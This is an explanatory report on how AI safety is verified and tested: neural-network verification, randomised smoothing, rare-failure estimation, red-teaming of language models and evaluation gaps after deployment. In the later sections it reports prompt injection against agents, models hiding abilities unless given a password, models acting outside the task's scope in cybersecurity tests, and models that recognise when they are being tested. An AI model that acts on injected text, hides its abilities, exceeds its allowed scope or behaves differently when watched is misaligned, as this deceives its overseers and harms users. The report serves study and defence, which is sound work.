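Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

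*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose someone wants to prove that *y* is at most 1.5. A million random tests would find no violation but would leave infinitely many inputs untested.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1. The second ReLU does too, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows both terms to equal 1 at once, which is impossible because *x*₁ − *x*₂ would have to be both 1 and −1.

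The verifier can get a better bound by splitting the problem. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. These two cases cover all the inputs, so *y* never exceeds 1, which proves the property. Alternating between bounding and splitting is called branch-and-bound. If the property had been "*y* is at most 0.5", the verifier could have refuted it with the counterexample *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.

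Modern verifiers use straight lines instead of plain ranges. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no split. Lines work better than ranges here because they keep track of how both terms depend on the same inputs.

In larger networks, even these lines are often too loose. The verifier may then have to split each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative into two cases, and each split can double the total number of cases. With 300 such units, the worst case is 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds settle most units without a split, but no known method is fast on every network. One set of test problems encodes logic puzzles as small networks. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, and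 nobody knows a fast general method for them.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its experimental version used 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network takes five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five possible pieces of advice, including a strong left turn and "clear of conflict".

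In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that extended a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities to ReLUs. They wrote ten properties for neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

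Verifiers can now check these networks easily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47, so some of the networks give advice that the properties forbid. Part of the gain since 2017 comes from faster hardware.

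Proofs suited this case unusually well. The model had only five inputs, each a physical quantity, so engineers could define "straight ahead and approaching" in numbers.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, on computers that cost the same to rent. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

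| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after tiny changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to the pixels | 123 of 200 |
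| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Excluding the small sentence classifiers, which account for almost a third of the problems, it settled 91%. Neither figure predicts success on a new network, because the organisers of each problem set chose its difficulty. For the CIFAR-100 set, for example, they left out images that a basic method could already verify.

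The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, but they contain operations that are hard to approximate with straight lines. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves little to check. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds but never splits, settled 46% of the main track.

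Most of the image problems concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to one image do not change the label the network gives it. A proof of local robustness covers all slightly altered versions of that image, but not those of other images. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's label is correct and provably stays the same after any small change.

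Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this lowers the networks' accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one network trained this way labelled 84% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66% for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, scored 57% and 35%, respectively. Without such training, many designs label more than 95% of these photographs correctly. A buyer would have to decide whether the proof is worth the additional mistakes.

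### Checking the verifier

Verifiers are software and have bugs. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false claim of proof can go unnoticed. In the competition, a tool that claimed a proof lost points only if another tool found a valid counterexample.

On the vision transformer problems, a verifier called ACT claimed to have proved all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, and ACT received full marks. But the problem set excludes images for which a search had already found a counterexample, and its designers warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers elsewhere as incorrect. We cannot tell from the competition results whether ACT's score reflects a real advance or a bug.

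Some problem sets now include problems with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples. These problems exposed an error even in α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A hospital or regulator would then have to trust only the checker.

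Rounding causes another gap. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but computers round after each step, and different machines may round differently. A counterexample near the boundary of a property can therefore be valid on one machine and invalid on another. Unless the verifier accounts for rounding, its proof strictly applies only to an idealised version of the network. At least one entrant, PyRAT, does account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

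### Properties without a formula

No verifier can prove the most useful claim about the sepsis alert, which is that it misses at most 20% of sepsis patients. A proof would need a formula that uses the network's inputs, such as blood pressure and lactate, to separate the records of patients who have sepsis from those of patients who do not. No such formula exists, and if one did, the hospital could use it instead of a learned model.

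*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, identifies two main limits on formal verification. It scales badly, and it often cannot deal with "semantic properties", which depend on what an input means, such as "the image shows a pedestrian", because they usually have no analytical form. The participants also observe that research on image classifiers concentrates on tiny changes to pixels, while rain, fog and altered scenes affect the images from real cameras.

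Researchers have tried to verify classifiers against more realistic changes to images. One VNN-COMP set tests whether an indoor robot's classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another approach puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate altered images, such as slanted versions of a handwritten digit. The verifier can then prove that the classifier recognises every image the generator can produce from a given range of settings. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 problems in the set that uses this approach. The proofs are relevant to real handwriting only if the generator produces realistic images, which people have to judge by looking at the images or by testing.

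Simpler properties can still be worth proving. If the lactate property failed, the counterexample would be a pair of hypothetical patients, and doctors could judge whether such patients might exist. A proof of the property would complement a statistical bound on the miss rate, because the proof would apply even to rare patients, while the bound would show whether the alert detects sepsis.

### Randomised smoothing

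When a network is too large for proofs, randomised smoothing can give a statistical certificate of local robustness. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact radius it certifies in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the network gives a noisy copy the label "cat" with probability *p*, which is above one half. If an attacker changes the original image by a distance *r*, that probability may fall. In the worst case, all the images that the network labels "cat" lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the probability falls to

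Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ )

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, which is the case for every change smaller than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could stay within this radius while turning one value from fully dark to fully bright, or while changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by about 2%.

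Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the tester estimates a lower limit from a sample, with the same exact binomial method that the hospital used for its miss rate. If 299 noisy copies all get the label "cat", *p* is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Raising the limit to 0.999 takes 2,995 copies, and the radius grows only to about 1.55. The certificate can be wrong if the sample of noise is unlucky. But the tester generates that noise, so the sample is random by design, and the certificate does not depend on whether the tested patients or images resemble future ones.

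The method treats the network as a black box and works on networks of any size. Its certificate covers only one input at a time and applies only to the smoothed system, which needs many runs for each answer and loses accuracy as the noise increases. Some verifiers in the competition make a similar compromise on large networks by using conformal prediction, which gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

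### What people have proved about language models

A language model has an enormous number of possible inputs. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every sequence. Proof becomes feasible only if the set of prompts has a structure that the verifier can use, such as a fixed grammar.

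Existing results cover small parts of the problem. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines the small network that classifies the list. Of the 1,080 regions of such lists in this set, α,β-CROWN proved 418 safe and found a counterexample in 662. But a counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any actual sentence, and some rewordings of a sentence may fall outside its region.

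*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyzes the whole of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). It checks whether the model's most likely next token stays the same after small changes to the numbers that represent the input. The check is not a complete proof, because part of the bound comes from 20 random changes and a safety factor of two.

The BEAVER method (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) can handle much larger models because it considers only one prompt at a time. A model gives each possible next token a probability, so the possible responses form a tree. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that response. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished branch, and a fixed program checks whether each completed response is acceptable.

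Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 70%, the unacceptable ones 5%, and the unfinished branches 25%. The probability of an acceptable response must then lie between 70% and 95%. This range narrows as the search continues. If the developers require 99%, they can already reject the model for this prompt.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random samples of responses. The researchers also drew prompts at random from a set of adversarial contexts and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts were risky for each model and task.

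Proving that a prompt is safe should be harder, especially for long responses, because BEAVER must find acceptable responses whose probabilities add up to nearly 1, and a model may spread that probability over a huge number of wordings. The result also depends on the checking program, which may be a learned classifier that makes mistakes. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, an established technique for verifying software and hardware, to the same step-by-step text generation.

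No published proof shows that a widely used chatbot refuses dangerous requests whatever the prompt. The NSF workshop's participants found strong bounds on language models difficult to achieve in practice. Scale is one reason, and another is that "dangerous request", like sepsis, has no formula that defines it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from networks to the effects of AI on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a quantitative safety guarantee for every sufficiently dangerous system, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of failure.

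The 17 researchers first point to the weakness of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also build in a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. The researchers compare AI with bridges. A quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers could measure the strength of steel, and nobody yet has an equally good theory of large neural networks.

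Critics object that real-world harm is too complicated to specify or model. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody can describe biology or society, or measure their present state, in enough detail for a strong guarantee. Ensuring that the specification captures what matters was already a problem for a single sepsis alert, and it is much harder for a system that can act anywhere.

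Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise, but reply that people can define harm for a particular context and use several specifications and world models, so that the guarantee does not depend on a single one. The world model can also be deliberately pessimistic and include more outcomes than could really occur. Where no proof is available, they would accept an estimated limit on the probability of harm. They add that testing also rests on strong assumptions, above all that the test inputs resemble those the system receives in use.

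The best defense of using a rough model is that it can still be safe if it overestimates the danger. But the model must include every relevant outcome, and it will omit any mechanism that nobody has thought of. The NSF report also warns that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make systems so cautious that they become less safe.

One VNN-COMP benchmark set is a small example of the proposal. Its network controls a simulated drone, its specification requires the drone to return to a stable position, and its world model is another small network, trained to imitate the physics of flight in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12. Engineers could test that world model against a real drone in a laboratory. For the sepsis alert, they would need a model of how infections progress and how tired nurses respond to repeated false alarms.

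## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they happen

When nobody can prove a system is safe, engineers have to run it and count its failures. The hospital tested its sepsis alert this way, and the alert could pass even if it missed one sepsis patient in five. But many safety claims are about failures that should happen at most once in a million cases, and a test on ordinary cases will usually contain none of them.

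### What a test without failures shows

If a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for small *p* is close to

upper limit = 3 / *n*

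If the sepsis alert had caught all 200 cases in its test, the hospital could have claimed a miss rate of at most 1.5%. Claiming a failure rate of at most one in a million requires three million cases without a failure.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly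 four million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher.

Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that ten thousand cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Wide deployment can therefore settle safety questions that test drives cannot, and the record of driverless taxis has begun to do so, but passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the evidence is collected. Strictly speaking, the count of miles also has to restart after each software update.

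### Searching for failures

Testers can learn more from each run if they choose the test conditions, usually in a simulator, instead of waiting for them to occur. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on safety-critical systems, covers falsification, which means finding at least one way in which a system fails, and methods for estimating the probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also discusses the search for the most likely failure. Likelihood matters because a search that doesn't account for it will find crashes too improbable to worry about, such as one in which a pedestrian runs backwards into the road.

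The tester lists what varies by chance, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise, and gives each possibility a probability. An optimiser picks a sequence of these disturbances, runs the simulator and gets a score, which it tries to lower. In a simple version from the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the subject, the score for a run without a failure is how far the system was from failing, which draws the search towards near misses. The score for a run that ends in failure is minus the probability of that sequence, so the search continues towards likelier failures.

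Adaptive stress testing does this step by step with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015, testing it on a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Their program controlled the random events in simulated encounters between aircraft. It earned a reward for a near collision, lost more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed, and at each step received the logarithm of the events' probability. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely near collision earned the highest total. The program was much better than random simulation at finding near collisions and at finding likely ones. In *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), Koren released an open-source toolbox for applying the method to other systems.

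In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied controllers for a simulated humanoid and a simulated car. The controllers failed so rarely that an optimiser searching for failures had almost nothing to learn from. The researchers trained a predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same controllers, then ran the final versions from the starting conditions the predictor rated most dangerous. They found failures in minutes to hours instead of days. The method works only if the final controller shares some weaknesses with the earlier versions.

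### Weighting the failures

A list of failures from a search doesn't show how often they happen, because the search targets them. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and weights each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose the sepsis alert sometimes freezes and sends no scores to the ward. The feed of laboratory results breaks down on one day in 1,000, and the alert freezes on a tenth of those days, or one day in 10,000 overall. The engineers simulate 1,000 days and break the feed on half of them.

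| Simulated day | Real probability | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed broken | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Feed working | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 |

The alert freezes on about 50 of the 500 days with a broken feed. Each freeze counts as 0.002, so the total is 0.1 over 1,000 days, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000. Without the weights, the engineers would have had to simulate about 500,000 days to see 50 freezes.

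The method can also give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the alert also freezes on one in 10,000 days when the feed is working, for example when two patients swap beds at midnight. The true rate is then one in 5,000. The 500 simulated days with a working feed have only a 5% chance of including such a freeze. In the other 95% of tests, the engineers would estimate about half the true rate. If they did see one, its weight of 1.998 would raise the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The average over many tests would be correct, but the hospital runs only one. Sandia National Laboratories warn about this problem, which they call weight degeneracy, in a tutorial.

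When engineers choose the test conditions by hand, their expectations influence the result. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call this "expert" bias. At NASA, they first use reinforcement learning to search for ways to cause failures, then use the failures they find to guide which conditions they make more common. This is probably better than guesswork, but any kind of failure the search misses will still be rare in the test.

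Long runs are also a problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If the test makes each of 100 steps 10% less likely than in reality, the run's weight is about 38,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) points out that earlier methods do not scale to such problems and proposes adjusting the disturbances to the current state of the system. The reduction in effort has been smaller for complete driving systems than in the hospital example. In 2018, Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a car on a highway and needed between a half and a twentieth of the effort of ordinary sampling.

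### Red-teaming language models

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. With a language model, the attack is usually a prompt, and the people or programs that write the prompts do the job of the optimiser.

A prompt that fails to get a harmful answer once may succeed on a later attempt, because most chatbots pick their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without special tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, they gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% and 63.9% of the requests, respectively. A learned classifier judged the answers, and its mistakes also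 accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model.

Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to avoid generating so many answers. They made a more harmful version of each model by shifting its internal activations in the direction that separates unsafe examples from safe ones. An answer with a probability of one in a million from the original model and one in 1,000 from the altered one gets a weight of 0.001. To keep the weights of long answers from becoming extreme, the altered model can write only the first few tokens and the original model the rest, so that every later step has a weight of 1. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. That comparison is weak evidence of the method's accuracy at rates far below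 one in 10,000, since 10,000 ordinary answers would usually contain no harmful ones.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. Suppose the method starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after a few tokens. If the model's activations suggest that one answer will turn out harmful, the method replaces it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0002. It replaces the other 99 with 50 answers drawn from among them, each with a weight of 0.0198. It repeats this process several times, then adds up the weights of the harmful answers to estimate how often they occur. The estimate is correct on average even if the method copies the wrong answers, but it is less precise.

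Samplers that favour failures can still miss some types of failure, as the engineers missed the bed swaps. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) checked for this by drawing a billion short answers from a small model and collecting genuine examples of rare behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. They compared these examples with the output of various samplers, and no sampler matched them closely while using little compute. Prompting and altered activations stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples caught up only after about a million runs, which used much of the compute that a sampler should save. A text search could recognise these behaviours, so more complicated ones will probably be harder to sample.

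### From a small test to millions of users

Even a good estimate for each tested prompt does not cover the prompts that users will write later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to forecast how likely the worst of those are to cause unwanted behaviour. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability of the behaviour, which may be above zero even if no sampled answer has shown it. They then work out how fast the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

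Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically succeeds with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 100,000 will succeed about 1.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues plot −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the number of prompts and fit a straight line to the ten highest values. They justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

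The researchers tested this method on generated prompts asking about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. They also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write the attacks, and chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the results differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

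In most of these experiments, the researchers defined success as the model producing one particular harmful sentence, because they could compute that sentence's probability directly. A smaller experiment that counted key words anywhere in the answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts. A bigger uncertainty, which the experiments do not resolve, is whether the line stays straight from 90,000 prompts to the 2.5 billion messages that, according to Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT reportedly receives each day. At that volume, even a failure that affects one message in a million would happen 2,500 times a day.

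Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to predict harm on unseen prompts, with good results. But they found that benign rewording can change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude, so test prompts need to resemble users' prompts in style as well as subject.

### When a search finds nothing

Testers cannot apply the 3/*n* rule to a search that finds no failures, because the rule requires random trials. The search may have missed failures because the optimiser got stuck, which Moss describes as a risk of a standard method for finding rare failures, or because the testers let it vary the wrong things. Jones and colleagues add that optimisers can find prompts too strange to come up in practice. *Science of Safe AI* lists the lack of adequate measures of coverage among the weaknesses of testing and simulation. Without such measures, testers often can't say how much they have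 left unsearched.

Evaluators can test a red team's search by planting faults in a model. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. If a red team finds 19 of 20 planted faults and no others, that is evidence that few others exist. It does not give a failure rate, because genuine faults may be harder to find than planted ones. A model that detects the test may also hide its faults from the red team.

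### Errors in the simulator

If the laboratory feed really breaks down on one day in 100, these breakdowns freeze the alert ten times as often as the engineers estimated. The engineers can correct this kind of error by changing the weight of each stored freeze from 0.002 to 0.02, without running another simulation. They can also try to reproduce each failure on the real system to find those that occur only in the simulator.

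Neither remedy helps with what the simulator leaves out. If simulated patients never swap beds, the engineers will not discover that fault however many days they simulate. Kalra and Paddock expected developers to need shortcuts such as simulation, but warned that uncertainty would remain, and wanted regulations designed to change as evidence arrives. For the alert, this would mean running a small trial on one ward and counting real freezes before the other wards switch it on.

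### A failure rate needs a denominator

For general-purpose systems, it is unclear what total the failures should be divided by. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the possible inputs and outputs are effectively unbounded, so no set of tests can "close the denominator" of the failure probability. It is also unclear what counts as one trial. Xun and colleagues mention OpenAI models that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could count this as one failure per test, per model run or per command, and would get very different rates. The 3/*n* rule also requires failures to be independent, which they are not when copies of a model share a weakness.

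Navaie replies that clinical trials cannot cover every kind of patient either, yet their rules have made claims about treatments more reliable. The comparison is fair, but researchers running a trial also state which patients they enrolled. A chatbot developer can similarly draw a random sample from last month's messages and report the failure rate per message. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past usage or a small public trial, and continuing to monitor usage to notice when it changes. A failure rate measured this way has a clear meaning for ordinary users, but attackers do not choose their prompts at random from last month's messages. For attackers, a developer can report only how hard the red team searched and what it found.

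## Why a test result may not hold after deployment

A test measures how one version of a system performs on one population of cases under test conditions. After release, the patients or users may be different, the developers may change the system, and a language model may behave differently because nobody is testing it any more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this difference between performance in pre-deployment tests and behaviour in real-world use an "evaluation gap".

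### When the cases change

Some kinds of distribution shift are easier to correct than others. If a hospital starts to admit older patients, the mix of cases changes, but a patient with given measurements is as likely to have sepsis as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the laboratory buys a machine that reports higher lactate values, the same reading now indicates a different likelihood of sepsis. This change in the relation between the measurements and the illness is called concept shift.

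Reweighting corrects for covariate shift. Suppose the alert missed 30 of 200 sepsis cases in its test. These were 15 of the 150 patients under 75 and 15 of the 50 older ones, who often have sepsis without a fever. At a second hospital, half of the sepsis patients are over 75. To predict the miss rate there, testers multiply each old case by

weight = share of such patients at the new hospital / share in the test

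The weight is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, for younger patients and 0.5/0.25, or 2, for older ones. The weighted misses add up to 10 + 30 = 40 out of 200, so the expected miss rate is 20% instead of 15%. This leaves no margin for sampling error below the 20% limit, so the second hospital cannot accept the claim that the miss rate is at most 20% with 95% confidence. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. The 50 older patients now account for half of the total weight, and the 200 weighted cases provide about as much information as 150 unweighted ones.

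In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues added such weights to conformal prediction, which sets a threshold by counting calibration cases. Their version sums the weights of the cases below the threshold instead of counting them.

Weighting the test results this way assumes that, within each age group, the alert misses the same share of sepsis cases at both hospitals. It also assumes that the test included every kind of patient the new hospital treats, because weighting cannot make up for a group with no cases. The weights must also be accurate, which is easy with two age groups, but with dozens of measurements someone has to estimate them with another model. The assumption about equal miss rates is the hardest to check because checking it requires sepsis cases from the new hospital, and with enough of those the hospital could run a new test instead.

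Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about how the cases change. Adaptive conformal inference corrects the threshold after every case. The hospital begins with the conformal rule set to a 20% limit, then updates the setting:

new setting = old setting + γ × (20% − error)

The error is 100% for a miss and 0% for a catch. With γ at 0.05, the setting drops by four percentage points after a miss and rises by one after a catch. Lowering the setting lowers the threshold, so the alert fires more often. When the setting is zero or below, the alert fires for everyone, so it cannot miss the next case. The alert can therefore miss at most 44 of the first 200 sepsis cases, however the patients change.

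This guarantee covers only the long-run average. The alert could miss every case in a bad week and make up for it with weeks of almost constant alarms. If the alert was missing fewer than 20% of cases, the rule would also keep raising the threshold until it missed more, unless the hospital capped the threshold at its starting value. The rule also assumes that each case's outcome is known before the next case arrives. That is realistic for forecasts of electricity demand, which can be checked against meter readings within hours, but much less so for sepsis.

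### When the system changes

The model is only one part of a product, so a developer can change how the product behaves without retraining the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test. Tests that send questions straight to a model also give inaccurate safety results for models that will work as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Testers cannot apply a standard correction because vulnerability varies too much between models.

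Giving a model new tools changes the consequences of a fault. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that such an attack on a chatbot may produce misleading text, while the same attack on an agent can make it run code or send out private data. They cite a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Testing the underlying model without access to a mailbox could not have revealed this flaw.

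Even one sentence in the prompt can change a test result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets on the simulated internet that were outside the task's scope. When the institute made it more explicit that internet access was off limits, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. The first rate is about 30 times the second, so neither is much help in predicting how the model will behave under a customer's own instructions.

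If makers had to repeat the whole assessment after every change, they might put off improvements to avoid the paperwork. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed makers of medical devices to use a predetermined change control plan instead. The maker describes future changes when it first applies for approval, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry them out without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a system that keeps learning after its release does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance.

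The plan for the sepsis alert might allow the maker to retrain the model once a year on recent patients, with the same inputs and intended purpose. Each new version would have to pass the test on 200 fresh sepsis cases, and the hospital would keep the old version if the new one failed. Extending the alert to children's wards would require a new application.

Such a plan should limit the number of attempts, because a maker that kept submitting bad versions could eventually get one through by luck. If the plan allowed ten attempts, each version could miss at most 25 of the 200 cases under the Bonferroni correction, instead of 30. Change plans also suit a maker that controls its own model. A company that rents a language model from a developer cannot describe next year's version in advance, so it can at most insist on a fixed version and retest before switching.

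Developers of language models can test a new model on past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next response, and checks the result. Testers then don't have to think of every situation in advance. The method is hardest to apply to agents, because testers may have to rebuild the files and websites the original agent was using.

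### When the model recognises the test

In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Language models can now often recognise tests too, without having been programmed to do so.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to each model, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the interaction served a real task or an assessment. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76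 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

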